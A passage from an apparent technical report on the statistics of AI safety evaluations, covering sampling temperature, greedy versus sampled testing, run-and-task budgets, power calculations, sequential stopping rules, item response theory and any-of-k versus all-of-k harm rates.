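Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $d$ is the number of dimensions of an action, such as the number of motors. $L$ limits how much the expected reward can change per unit of change in the actions, added up over all steps. With $L = 10$, $d = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, switching off the noise changes the expected reward by at most 1 point. Parameter-based noise has a bound of the same form, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

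The parameters that work best with noise may not be the best ones without it. Montenegro and colleagues show that when the noise is turned off, these parameters perform at most $2L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ worse than the best deterministic policy, and they construct a case where they perform at least $0.28L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ worse. Less noise therefore gives a better guarantee, but it can slow down learning. Under their weaker assumptions, halving the noise multiplies their bound on the amount of training data needed by 16.

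These results are about expected reward, and they require rewards and next-state probabilities to change gradually with the action. Harm often begins abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a robot arm stops 2 cm short of a worker's hand, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm shifts its stopping point. The arm touches the hand in 2.3% of movements with the noise on, and never with it off. The noise might barely change a reward for stopping near a target. A deterministic test gives the right contact rate if the noise is off in deployment, but misses the danger if it's on.

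The guarantee also doesn't apply to most decisions by language models, because these are choices between discrete actions, such as keeping or deleting a file, with no gradual steps between them.

### Forty Atari agents under eleven policies

Jang and colleagues tested how the same trained agent behaves with different amounts of randomness. They trained five agents on each of eight Atari games with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that produces stochastic policies. They had each agent play its game 100 times under each of eleven policies. One policy always took the most probable action, and five sampled at temperatures from 0.1 to 10. The rest used a flatter distribution over actions or excluded the one or two least likely actions before sampling.

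The average scores show no general winner:

| Game | Deterministic | Temperature 1, as in training | Best of the eleven policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 1,056 | 1,106 (temperature 0.5) |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 96.6 | 98.2 (deterministic) |
| Breakout | 154 | 205 | 242 (temperature 0.5) |
| Enduro | 775 | 678 | 787 (temperature 0.1) |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.1 (temperature 1, least likely action excluded) |
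| Kung Fu Master | 22,803 | 13,740 | 31,318 (temperature 0.1) |
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 (deterministic) |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 2,405 | 3,894 (deterministic) |

Jang and colleagues tested eight games, and the deterministic policy did better than the policy as trained, at temperature 1, in five of them and worse in three. They emphasise that some randomness beat the deterministic policy in five of the eight, but this compares one deterministic policy with the best of ten stochastic ones, chosen after seeing the scores. In Enduro, the difference of 12 points is only about one standard error, even if all 500 plays per policy count as independent.

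The large differences are still informative. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raised the average Breakout score by 57%, while sampling at temperature 1 lowered the average Qbert score by 38%. Jang and colleagues suggest that randomness may help an agent escape repetitive loops or cope with situations that look the same but differ, like the exits on the driver's road. They didn't test this directly.

They also measured stability as the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average, and highlighted a rise from 0.00 to 2.90 in Pong. The 2.90 comes from one of the flattened policies, whose average score was only 2.8 on a scale from −21 to 21. Dividing by an average so close to zero inflates the ratio. At temperature 2, the ratio in Pong was 0.38.

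More randomness didn't always lower the worst score. In Kung Fu Master, going from the deterministic policy to temperature 0.5 lowered the average score from 22,803 to 19,290 but raised the lowest from 3,400 to 8,000. In Qbert, temperature 1 lowered both the average and the lowest score. These are game scores, not harms, but they show that a deterministic test can poorly predict the stochastic policy's average or worst results.

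### Refusals at different temperatures

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether language models respond consistently to harmful requests. Four openly available models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) each answered 876 requests at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature. This produced 20 responses to each request from each model, or 70,080 in total. A larger language model graded each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

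Larsen's stability index is the share of responses to a request that fall into the most common of these categories. If a model refuses 14 times out of 20 and complies 6 times, the index is 0.7. For the table below, he calculated it separately at each temperature from the five seeds:

| Temperature | Average index, four models | Requests with mixed decisions, four models | One response matches the majority, Llama 3.1 8B |
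|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | 7.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.959 | 13.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.950 | 16.8% | 92.8% |
| 1 | 0.942 | 19.4% | 90.3% |

The mixed decisions at temperature 0 came partly from numerical effects and partly from the grader, which sometimes gave identical responses different labels. The increase with temperature appeared in all four models, although Qwen 3 8B levelled off after 0.7.

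On average across the models, 24.9% of requests had mixed decisions over all 20 responses. Many of these involved partial help, so the share fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. Llama 3.1 8B's responses were especially unstable for requests for copyrighted text but very consistent for self-harm requests.

When Larsen pooled all four temperatures for Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority 92.5% of the time and the majority of three responses matched it 95.1% of the time. He recommends using at least three responses per request. But the single-response figure is the same measure as the stability index. If 14 of 20 responses are refusals, the index is 14/20, and so is the chance that a randomly picked response is a refusal. The figures here differ slightly from the model's published index because they use a different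 grader.

The larger problem is that Larsen treats the majority label as the truth. A request that gets a harmful answer 30% of the time counts as safe if most of the sampled answers are refusals. The chance of that is 84% with five responses and 95% with 20, so collecting more responses makes the evaluator more likely to call this request safe. Reporting the rate of harmful answers instead of the majority label avoids this problem.

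One sampled response to each of the 876 requests is also enough for an unbiased estimate of the average harm rate. An evaluator needs repeated responses to find out which requests are dangerous and how often they lead to harm.

A high stability index doesn't mean that a model is safe, since a model that always complies scores a perfect 1. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical systems because they make responses more consistent, but Llama 3.1 8B complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of responses compared with 5.9% across all four temperatures. Larsen suggests that high-temperature answers may be too incoherent to help with the request. All four models were small, and he notes that larger models may behave differently.

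### Does determinism hide rare failures?

Thinking Machines Lab, which developed the batch-invariant routines that made 1,000 completions identical, treats unwanted variation in a model's output as a bug. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that determinism should not be the default for using or testing language models, though they accept that it is valuable for debugging, regression tests (which check whether an update has broken something) and some scientific audits.

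Exact repeats help with investigating failures and testing changes to instructions. If an agent deletes a customer's file, an investigator can replay the run and inspect the step where it went wrong. If the output changes after a developer edits the instructions, the developer knows that random sampling didn't cause the change. The new output may still be fragile, since another small edit could change it again.

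The main safety argument against deterministic testing concerns rare failures. Suppose that 1% of a model's sampled answers to a prompt are harmful but its greedy answer is safe. A user who requests 16 independent answers has a 15% chance of seeing at least one harmful one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{16} = 0.149$$

Testers who use greedy decoding on this prompt will find no harm, however many times they repeat the test. If they sampled only one answer, they would also miss the harm 99% of the time, but sampling more answers to the same prompt can eventually reveal it.

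Joshi and colleagues also report much larger gaps on a set of attack prompts:

| Model | Harmful greedy answers | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% |

One paper concludes that stronger models look safer under greedy decoding, but that greedy decoding misses more of their risk. The evidence is weak, partly because the caption of the paper's table refers to "our simulations", so it's unclear whether the figures come from real model outputs. The comparison also changes two things at once, by turning on the randomness and giving the model eight chances to fail instead of one.

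The second change could explain most of the gap. If DeepSeek-R1-Distill gave a harmful answer 4% of the time on every prompt, barely above the greedy rate of 3%, eight samples would include at least one harmful answer on 28% of prompts. But if the model under sampling always gave harmful answers on 28% of prompts and never on the rest, its harm rate for a single answer would be 28%. The table is consistent with any single-answer rate from 4% to 28%.

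For Phi-2, the same calculation gives a range from 16% to 75%, so its sampled answers could be harmful less often than its greedy ones. To measure the effect of randomness alone, the evaluator has to compare one greedy answer with one sampled answer on each prompt, averaging the sampled result over many samples.

Joshi and colleagues summarise the gap with an "illusion index", the share of the eight-sample risk that is missing from the greedy result. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the index is (28 − 3)/28 = 0.89. It would still be 0.86 if greedy and sampled answers were both harmful 4% of the time and the failures were spread evenly across prompts. So the index can be high even when greedy decoding doesn't understate the risk of a single answer.

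Larsen's experiment used real responses and gives each side some support. At higher temperatures, the models made mixed decisions on more requests, so greedy testing alone would make them look more consistent than they are under sampling. But Llama 3.1 8B complied less often at temperature 1, so greedy testing does not always understate average harm.

Many of the failures in his data also occurred frequently. Among the 454 model-request pairs with at least one compliant response, the median expected number of attempts needed for the model to comply was two, which corresponds to compliance about half the time. Twenty responses per request are too few to rule out rarer failures.

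Distinguishing repeatable output from greedy output resolves much of the dispute. The definition of exact determinism in *Stochastic CHAOS* excludes sampling, but a sampled run is also repeatable if the seed and the arithmetic are fixed. Testers can therefore run an agent with 300 different seeds, estimate its harm rate from the results and replay any harmful run exactly.

If developers then use the harmful runs to improve the agent, they need new seeds for the next test. Otherwise, they could keep changing the agent until none of those 300 runs is harmful, without making it safer in other runs.

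### Choosing settings for a claim

The right settings depend on what the evaluator wants to claim:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| A product has a certain harm rate in ordinary use | Sampled runs at the product's settings |
| A controller that ships without noise is safe | Deterministic runs from many starting situations |
| A particular sequence of actions caused an incident | An exact replay with the original seed and set-up |
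| A model stays below a harm limit at any setting users may choose | Separate tests across the permitted range |

A test of ordinary use should match the product's temperature and its other settings. If the company later raises the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the old result describes a policy that customers no longer use.

A deterministic product still needs tests on many inputs. If it gives a harmful answer to one wording of a request, everyone who uses that wording will get the same answer, apart from numerical effects. Repeating a failed request won't help an attacker, but rewording it slightly might. Evaluators should therefore use their runs to test different wordings and situations rather than repeat the same input.

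Testing a range of settings matters most when users control them, as they do when a company publishes a model's weights. The evaluator should report each setting separately, because an average can hide a dangerous one. The highest observed rate tends to overstate the true rate at that setting. If the true harm rate is 2% at each of three settings and testers make 100 independent runs at each, the highest of the three observed rates will average 3.2%. New runs at the setting with the highest observed rate give an unbiased estimate of its harm rate.

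## How many runs are needed, and over how many tasks?

After choosing a policy's settings, an evaluator must divide the budget between tasks and runs. Suppose the test has $n$ tasks with $m$ runs each. As before, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the harm rate between tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs on the same task.

The observed rate on one task differs from the overall rate for two reasons. The task may be more or less dangerous than average, which contributes $\sigma_b^2$, and its $m$ runs may happen to go well or badly, which contributes $\sigma_w^2/m$. Averaging over $n$ independently chosen tasks divides both parts by $n$:

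$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{observed rate}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the second. The table uses the earlier worked example, with a harm rate of 20%, an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5 and 100 tasks, so both variances are 0.08. The last column is for a claim about a single task on which the agent causes harm 60% of the time.

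| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, similar tasks in general | Standard error, one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 points | 49 points |
| 3 | 300 | 3.3 points | 28 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.0 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |

Going from 10 to 1,000 runs per task adds 99,000 runs. This improves the general estimate by about 0.1 points, but makes the estimate for each task ten times as precise. Testers therefore need more runs per task to investigate one incident and more tasks to make a general claim.

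Miller works through a case with a lower ICC, in which the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance 1/6. A second answer to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

He also describes a way to reach that limit without repeats. If a single token decides the outcome and the evaluator can see the model's token probabilities, the probability can serve as the score. This removes all within-question variance, but it doesn't work for agents or for models that reason before they answer.

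Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for drawing more answers per question. In Miller's example, success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and greedy decoding turns every rate above 50% into 100% and every rate below 50% into 0%. This removes the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 under both sampling and greedy decoding, but drawing more answers reduces it only under sampling.

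### Dividing a budget

The best number of runs per task depends on what tasks and runs cost. Let $c_t$ be the cost of adding a task and $c_r$ the cost of one run. A test costs $n(c_t + mc_r)$, and multiplying this by the variance removes $n$:

$$\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)(c_t + mc_r) = \sigma_b^2c_t + \sigma_w^2c_r + m\,\sigma_b^2c_r + \frac{\sigma_w^2c_t}{m}$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One grows with $m$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

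$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r} \times \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

Suppose that writing and checking a task costs \$90 and a run costs \$10. With equal variances, the best number is $\sqrt{9 \times 1} = 3$. A budget of \$12,000 then gives these options:

| Runs per task | Tasks | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 63 | 630 | 3.7 points |
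| 30 | 30 | 900 | 5.2 points |

The plan with 30 runs per task uses three times as many runs in total as the best plan, but its standard error is 60% higher. The exact number of runs per task matters little near the best value, since choosing two or five would raise the standard error by less than 0.1 points. At these prices, the best number is between two and five runs per task for the ICCs of 0.30 to 0.77 that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for agents.

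If the tasks already exist, adding one requires almost nothing beyond the run itself, and the formula gives a number below 1. The evaluator should then run each task once and repeat tasks only when there are no new ones left.

*Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, recommends using at least three rewordings of each question instead of repeating the same wording, and spending the rest of the budget on more questions. Each rewording also gets a newly sampled response, so averaging over rewordings reduces both the effect of wording and the sampling noise, while averaging over repeats reduces only the noise. This advice fits claims that cover different wordings, but not a claim about one exact prompt.

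Repeats are more useful when an evaluator compares two similar models on the same tasks. The models tend to find the same tasks hard, so much of the between-task variance cancels out in the difference between their scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from repeated answers, so the variance from repeated answers was about 36 times as large. Even if a new task took no more resources than a repeat, the best number of repeats per task would be $\sqrt{36} = 6$.

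### Telling a 10% harm rate from a 15% one

A power calculation shows how large a test must be to detect a given difference. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of that size if it exists. Suppose one policy has a harm rate of 10% and another has 15%, and the evaluator makes $n$ independent runs of each. The standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2175}{n}}$$

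At the 5% level, the evaluator reports a difference if the observed gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around the true gap, and 80% of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true gap of 5 points therefore has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.2175}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

This is the number for each policy, so the whole comparison takes about 1,360 runs. Other pairs of rates need very different numbers:

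| True harm rates | Independent runs per policy |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |

Detecting an increase from 1% to 1.5% takes about 11 times as many runs as detecting an increase from 10% to 15%, even though the relative increase is the same.

With only 100 runs per policy, a test has about 19% power to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 15%, so it would miss the difference about four times out of five. When it did find a difference, it would exaggerate it, because the observed gap has to be at least 9 points to count as significant and the true gap is only 5.

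Clustering multiplies these numbers by the design effect. With an ICC of 0.5, ten runs per task and separate tasks for each policy, the 680 runs become about 3,750, spread over 375 tasks. If each policy had only 100 tasks of its own, the choice of tasks alone would leave a standard error of 3.3 points on the difference. Power for a general claim could then not exceed about 33%, however many times the evaluator ran each task.

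### Three samples per prompt or 100?

Many safety benchmarks collect one to three responses per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) argues for many more.

Broadwater gave four models about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. The shallow version used three responses per prompt at temperature 0. The deep version used 100 responses at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. A language model graded the responses. Anything other than a safe, coherent answer counted as a failure, including gibberish and answers that sidestepped a harmful request without refusing it.

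In the shallow test, two openly available models had almost the same safety score, 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.978 for Gemma 3N E4B. With 100 responses at temperature 0, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide differences that matter in use.

The number of responses can't explain this result. The safety score gives full credit for a safe answer and half credit for one that sidesteps the request. In the deep test, 80.5% of Gemma's responses were safe and 14.1% sidestepped, so its score was 0.805 + 0.5 × 0.141 = 0.876. Three responses per prompt estimate the same average with more noise. If the responses are independent, the standard error is at most about 0.017, so the reported 0.978 is about six standard errors above 0.876. A difference in how the two tests scored or combined the responses is a more likely cause.

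In a related paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater tested the same four models on about 225 prompts. With three responses per prompt, three of the models failed in roughly 7% to 11% of responses and the fourth in 31.9%. Directly counting failures in this shallow test was therefore enough to identify the worst model.

### Do estimates settle after 20 to 50 samples?

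Broadwater also reports that estimated failure rates rise with the number of responses per prompt, then settle after about 20 to 50. But the expected value of an average failure rate is the true rate whether the evaluator collects one response or 100, so any rise comes from chance or from a change in the test.

The share of prompts with at least one failure has to rise as more responses are sampled per prompt, as it did in the eight-sample test by Joshi and colleagues. If every prompt has a 2% failure rate, that share is 6% after three responses and 87% after 100. The paper on 90 prompts shows this effect, since every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the deep test.

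A curve that settles is also weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because each new response can change the average less as responses accumulate. After 50 responses, one more can change the average by at most 2 points, however far it is from the truth. If the true failure rate on a prompt is 10%, the standard error after 50 responses is still 4.2 points.

Rare failures make this worse. A prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 60% chance of producing no failures in 50 responses, in which case the estimate stays at zero throughout. Broadwater suggests that testers could stop sampling once an estimate stabilises, but on this prompt they would usually stop with an estimate of zero.

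Going from 3 responses per prompt to 100 makes the average over many prompts only slightly more precise. If Gemma's failures had an ICC of 0.5, the standard error of its failure rate on similar prompts would fall from 3.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The choice of prompts can matter much more. In an earlier calibration test at temperature 0, Gemma failed in about 5.5% of responses to a different set of safety prompts, compared with 19.5% in the main test. Raising the temperature to 1 in the calibration test only increased the rate to 7.6%.

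There is still a case for 100 responses per prompt. A prompt with a 5% failure rate will show no failures in three responses 86% of the time, but in 100 responses less than 1% of the time, so sampling many responses is good at finding intermittent failures on known prompts. It can also be cheap. Broadwater estimates that 50 responses to each of 225 prompts cost \$0.95 per model, including grading, which is less than a hundredth of a cent per response. If a new prompt cost \$1 to write and check, and the ICC were 0.5, the budget formula would give over 100 responses per prompt. However, AIR-BENCH has more prompts than Broadwater used, and those are already written.

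### Stopping early without losing control of errors

If evaluators stop as soon as the answer seems clear, as they often want to, the usual significance tests produce too many false positives. Suppose two policies have the same harm rate, and an evaluator compares them at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of runs, stopping at the first significant result. The evaluator then has about a 19% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, because each comparison is another chance of a false positive.

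In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) applied Barnard's test after every new trial in simulated comparisons of robot policies. Barnard's test is a standard method for comparing two success rates from a fixed number of trials, and repeating it this way raised the rate of false positives above the chosen level. The paper's alternative, STEP, allows a decision after any trial up to a maximum that the evaluator sets in advance.

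STEP limits the total chance of a false alarm, and raises that limit with each trial. If the final limit is 5% and the maximum is 500 trials per policy, the limit rises by 0.01 percentage points per trial. Before the test begins, a computer goes through the trials in order and calculates how likely each possible pair of success counts would be if the two policies were equally good, using a range of possible success rates. At each trial, it marks as many pairs as it can as grounds for stopping while keeping the total chance of a false alarm within the limit so far. During the test, the evaluator only has to look up whether the current pair of counts is marked.

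The number of trials therefore adapts to the size of the difference:

| Comparison | Observed success rates | Maximum trials per policy | STEP's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, two stages of training | 56% and 92% | 50 | After 19 trials |
| Folding a towel, same data | 56% and 92% | 500 | After 23 trials |
| Placing a carrot, more or fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | None |
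| Stacking cubes in simulation, two models | 0% and 3% | 500 | After 225 trials |

Increasing the maximum from 50 to 500 trials delayed the towel decision by only four trials. The undecided carrot comparison doesn't show that the distracting objects had no effect. Snyder and colleagues calculate that confirming a difference of that size would require a maximum of about 500 trials.

The cube-stacking result is the most relevant to harm rates because both rates are close to zero. The error limit for that test was 1%. Two other valid methods needed 329 and 417 trials to reach the same decision. Over three simulated tasks, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than these methods. But the true success rates in the experiments on real and simulated robots are unknown, so these experiments can't confirm that the decisions were right. The evidence for error control comes from the mathematics and from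 separate simulations with known rates.

One of those other methods belongs to a family called safe, anytime-valid inference, which needs no maximum. A simple version can test whether an agent exceeds a harm limit of 10%. The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and picks a higher rate to test against, such as 15%. Each harmful run multiplies the score by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and each safe run multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

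$$0.10 \times 1.5 + 0.90 \times 0.944 = 1$$

so the expected score stays at 1. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can check the score after every run and conclude that the agent exceeds the limit as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. If the true rate is 15%, this takes about 250 runs on average. The price of having no maximum is lower power in close comparisons, as Snyder and colleagues found when success rates differed by 10 points.

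Both methods assume independent trials, and STEP works only for results with two outcomes, such as harm or no harm. In the towel test, the robot made ten attempts from each of five starting positions. If the intraclass correlation (ICC) between attempts from the same position were 0.5, these 50 trials would give about as much information about new positions as nine independent trials. An evaluator of AI agents can avoid this problem by drawing a new task for every run.

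The observed rates can also be biased even when the stopping rule is valid. Tests tend to stop early when chance has exaggerated the difference, so the difference measured at that point is usually too large. If the size of the difference matters, the evaluator can estimate it from a fixed number of new runs.

### Choosing a few informative prompts

Another way to save runs is to choose the prompts that reveal the most about a model. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried this in a study with the UK AI Security Institute. They collected responses from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts, or items. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams, uses a formula much like that of NIST's mixed model, with an ability $\theta_m$ for each model $m$ and a difficulty $b_j$ for each item $j$. It adds a discrimination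 $a_j$ for each item. The probability of a safe response is

$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\bigr)}$$

Discrimination measures how sharply an item separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. The information an item provides about a model's ability is $a_j^2P_{mj}(1-P_{mj})$, which is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. An adaptive test gives the model the most informative item, updates the estimate of the model's ability and then picks the next item.

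*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares adaptive and random selection of test items on eight benchmarks. On three of them, about ten adaptively selected items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and cut the cost of running the benchmark by 97% to 99%. The advantage shrank with more items, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The paper reports savings of at least 80% on every benchmark where adaptive selection could closely reproduce the full ranking of models.

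These results concern scores and rankings, and the same method is poorly suited to measuring rare failures. An item that a model passes 99% of the time gives about 1/25 as much information as an equally discriminating item that it passes half the time, so an adaptive test avoids prompts that the model rarely fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed items that every model passed or every model failed, since these can't distinguish the models. The reduced test would therefore miss a new model's failure on a prompt that all earlier models had passed.

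The data also include only one response per model and item, at temperature 0. The formula's probabilities come from patterns across models and items, not from repeated runs, so they can't show that a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt 1% of the time. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from some of the models again, the scores changed on a median of 2.8% of items in one benchmark and 25% in another. Part of that variation came from the graders.

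Using only selected items also limits precision. A fixed test of 25 items estimated scores for refusing harmful requests with a typical error of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. That error is small enough for ranking models whose scores differ widely, but too large to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 3%. Selected items are more useful for checking each new version of a model for large changes, and testers can use the runs they save to estimate the harm rate on randomly chosen tasks.

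## Which failure rate should be reported?

After running an agent several times on each of many tasks, an evaluator still has to decide which number to report. Three rates are common, and they can differ widely for the same runs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that one run on task $i$ contains the scored event, such as a deleted file, and let $n$ be the number of tasks. The average rate is the mean of $p_i$. The any-of-k rate is the probability that the event happens at least once in $k$ independent runs on the same task, and the all-of-k rate is the probability that it happens in every one of them. Evaluators average both across tasks:

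$$\text{any-of-}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr], \qquad \text{all-of-}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^k$$

With $k = 1$, both equal the average rate. For larger $k$, each rate answers a different question:

| Situation | Rate to report |
|---|---|
| A customer gives the agent a task once | Average harm rate |
| A user or attacker can try $k$ times, or a customer repeats the same job $k$ times | Any-of-k harm rate |
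| The agent has to work every time in $k$ runs | All-of-k success rate |
| One safe run out of $k$ is enough, because a reliable check picks it out | All-of-k harm rate |

Evaluators should choose $k$ based on how people will use the system. If the disk agent deletes the file in 2% of runs, a customer who runs the same clean-up every month has a 22% chance ($1 - 0.98^{12}$) of at least one deletion in a year. None of these rates measures how bad a harmful run is; measuring that requires a severity measure such as CVaR.

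### Origins in code generation and customer service

The any-of-k rate became common through tests of code-writing models, where it is called pass@k. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems, checking each program with unit tests. They took the measure from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100. On one problem, a single program was correct only 0.5% of the time, but 100 attempts at that rate have a 39% chance of including a correct one.

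The higher figure is useful only if someone can recognise the correct program. An improved version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues chose one program per problem by its average log-probability per token, without using the unit tests, only 44.5% of the problems were solved. Accidental harm, such as an agent deleting a customer's file in one of 100 runs, occurs whether or not anyone identifies the run that caused it.

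*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the all-of-k rate, under the name pass^k, because customer service needs agents that succeed every time. Agents helped simulated customers with tasks such as returning an order. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks, but its all-of-8 rate was only about 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, its all-of-8 rate would have been 2%, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

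### When "optimistic" becomes "pessimistic"

Bjarnason and colleagues call the any-of-k rate an optimistic bound and the all-of-k rate a pessimistic one. These labels fit success rates. If the scored event is harm, the any-of-k rate is the pessimistic one, because a single bad run is enough to count against the system. The two versions are linked:

$$\text{any-of-}k \text{ harm rate} = 1 - \text{all-of-}k \text{ safe rate}$$

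"Bound" is also misleading, since the any-of-10 rate can be higher than the any-of-5 rate.

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) applied the all-of-k rate to safety. It tested four models on 110 ordinary office requests in which the agent could cause harm. In one, the agent has to schedule a meeting about an employee's departure without revealing the news on a shared calendar. Each model attempted each task five times. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, so its any-of-5 harm rate was 27.3%. Claude Fable 5.1's was 62.7%.

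The other two models show why the choice of rate matters:

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with harm in at least one of five attempts | 76.4% | 90.9% |
| Tasks with harm in all five attempts | 53.6% | 48.2% |
| Range of possible average harm rates | 58% to 72% | 57% to 82% |

Gemini looks safer by the any-of-5 rate, but DeepSeek looks safer by the all-of-5 rate. The ranges in the last row follow from the other two rows, because a task with mixed results had between one and four harmful attempts. These ranges overlap, so the figures can't show which model caused harm more often on average.

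Two features of the test probably raised the harm rates. Li and colleagues built the tasks from examples on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had acted unsafely in two out of three runs, so the rates don't describe office work in general. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the attempts, and it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of the 300 attempts checked. False alarms can raise an any-of-k rate more than an average rate. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe attempts at random, a perfectly safe agent will have an average harm rate of 2% but an any-of-5 harm rate of 9.6%.

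### One average, many any-of-k rates

An evaluator can't calculate the any-of-k rate from the average alone. Suppose an agent has an average harm rate of 10%. If every task has a harm rate of 10%, the any-of-10 rate is $1 - 0.9^{10}$ = 65%. If the agent always causes harm on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, repeating a task changes nothing and the any-of-10 rate is 10%. The middle row below uses a beta distribution with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5:

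| Harm rates across tasks | Average | Any-of-10 | All-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65% | Practically zero |
| Beta distribution, ICC of 0.5 | 10% | 26% | 1.3% |
| 100% on a tenth of tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the average harm rate per run is 10%, the any-of-10 rate must be between 10% and 65%. For the same average, the any-of-k rate is lower when harm is concentrated in fewer tasks, because extra runs add little on a task where harm is already likely.

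The agent in the last row is not necessarily the safest. An attacker who can only repeat a randomly assigned request does worst against this agent, but an attacker who can choose the request may find one that works on the first attempt.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reran 152 reworded instructions that had each already led an agent based on Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause harm once. In five more runs per instruction, the agent caused harm in 57.6% of all runs, and at least once on 87.5% of the instructions. If every instruction had the same harm rate, the second figure would be about 98.6%, so the rates probably differ between instructions, and some may be low or zero. Because the instructions were chosen for having caused harm before, neither figure estimates the harm rate of reworded instructions in general.

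The paper calls an instruction's harm reproducible if it recurs at least once in five runs. This is a lenient test, since an instruction with a harm rate of 10% would pass it 41% of the time.

### Estimating the rates from a limited number of runs

Suppose testers run a task $m$ times and find harm in $c$ runs. Any $k$ of those runs are themselves $k$ independent runs, so each group of $k$ has a probability of $(1-p)^k$ of containing no harm. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ possible groups, and $\binom{m-c}{k}$ of them contain only safe runs. The share of groups with at least one harmful run is therefore an unbiased estimate of the any-of-k rate, meaning that it is correct on average over many repeats of the test:

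$$\widehat{\text{any-of-}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

If one of ten runs is harmful and $k = 5$, there are 252 possible groups of five runs, and 126 of them contain only safe runs. The estimate is 0.50 because each group contains half of the runs, so the harmful run has an even chance of being included.

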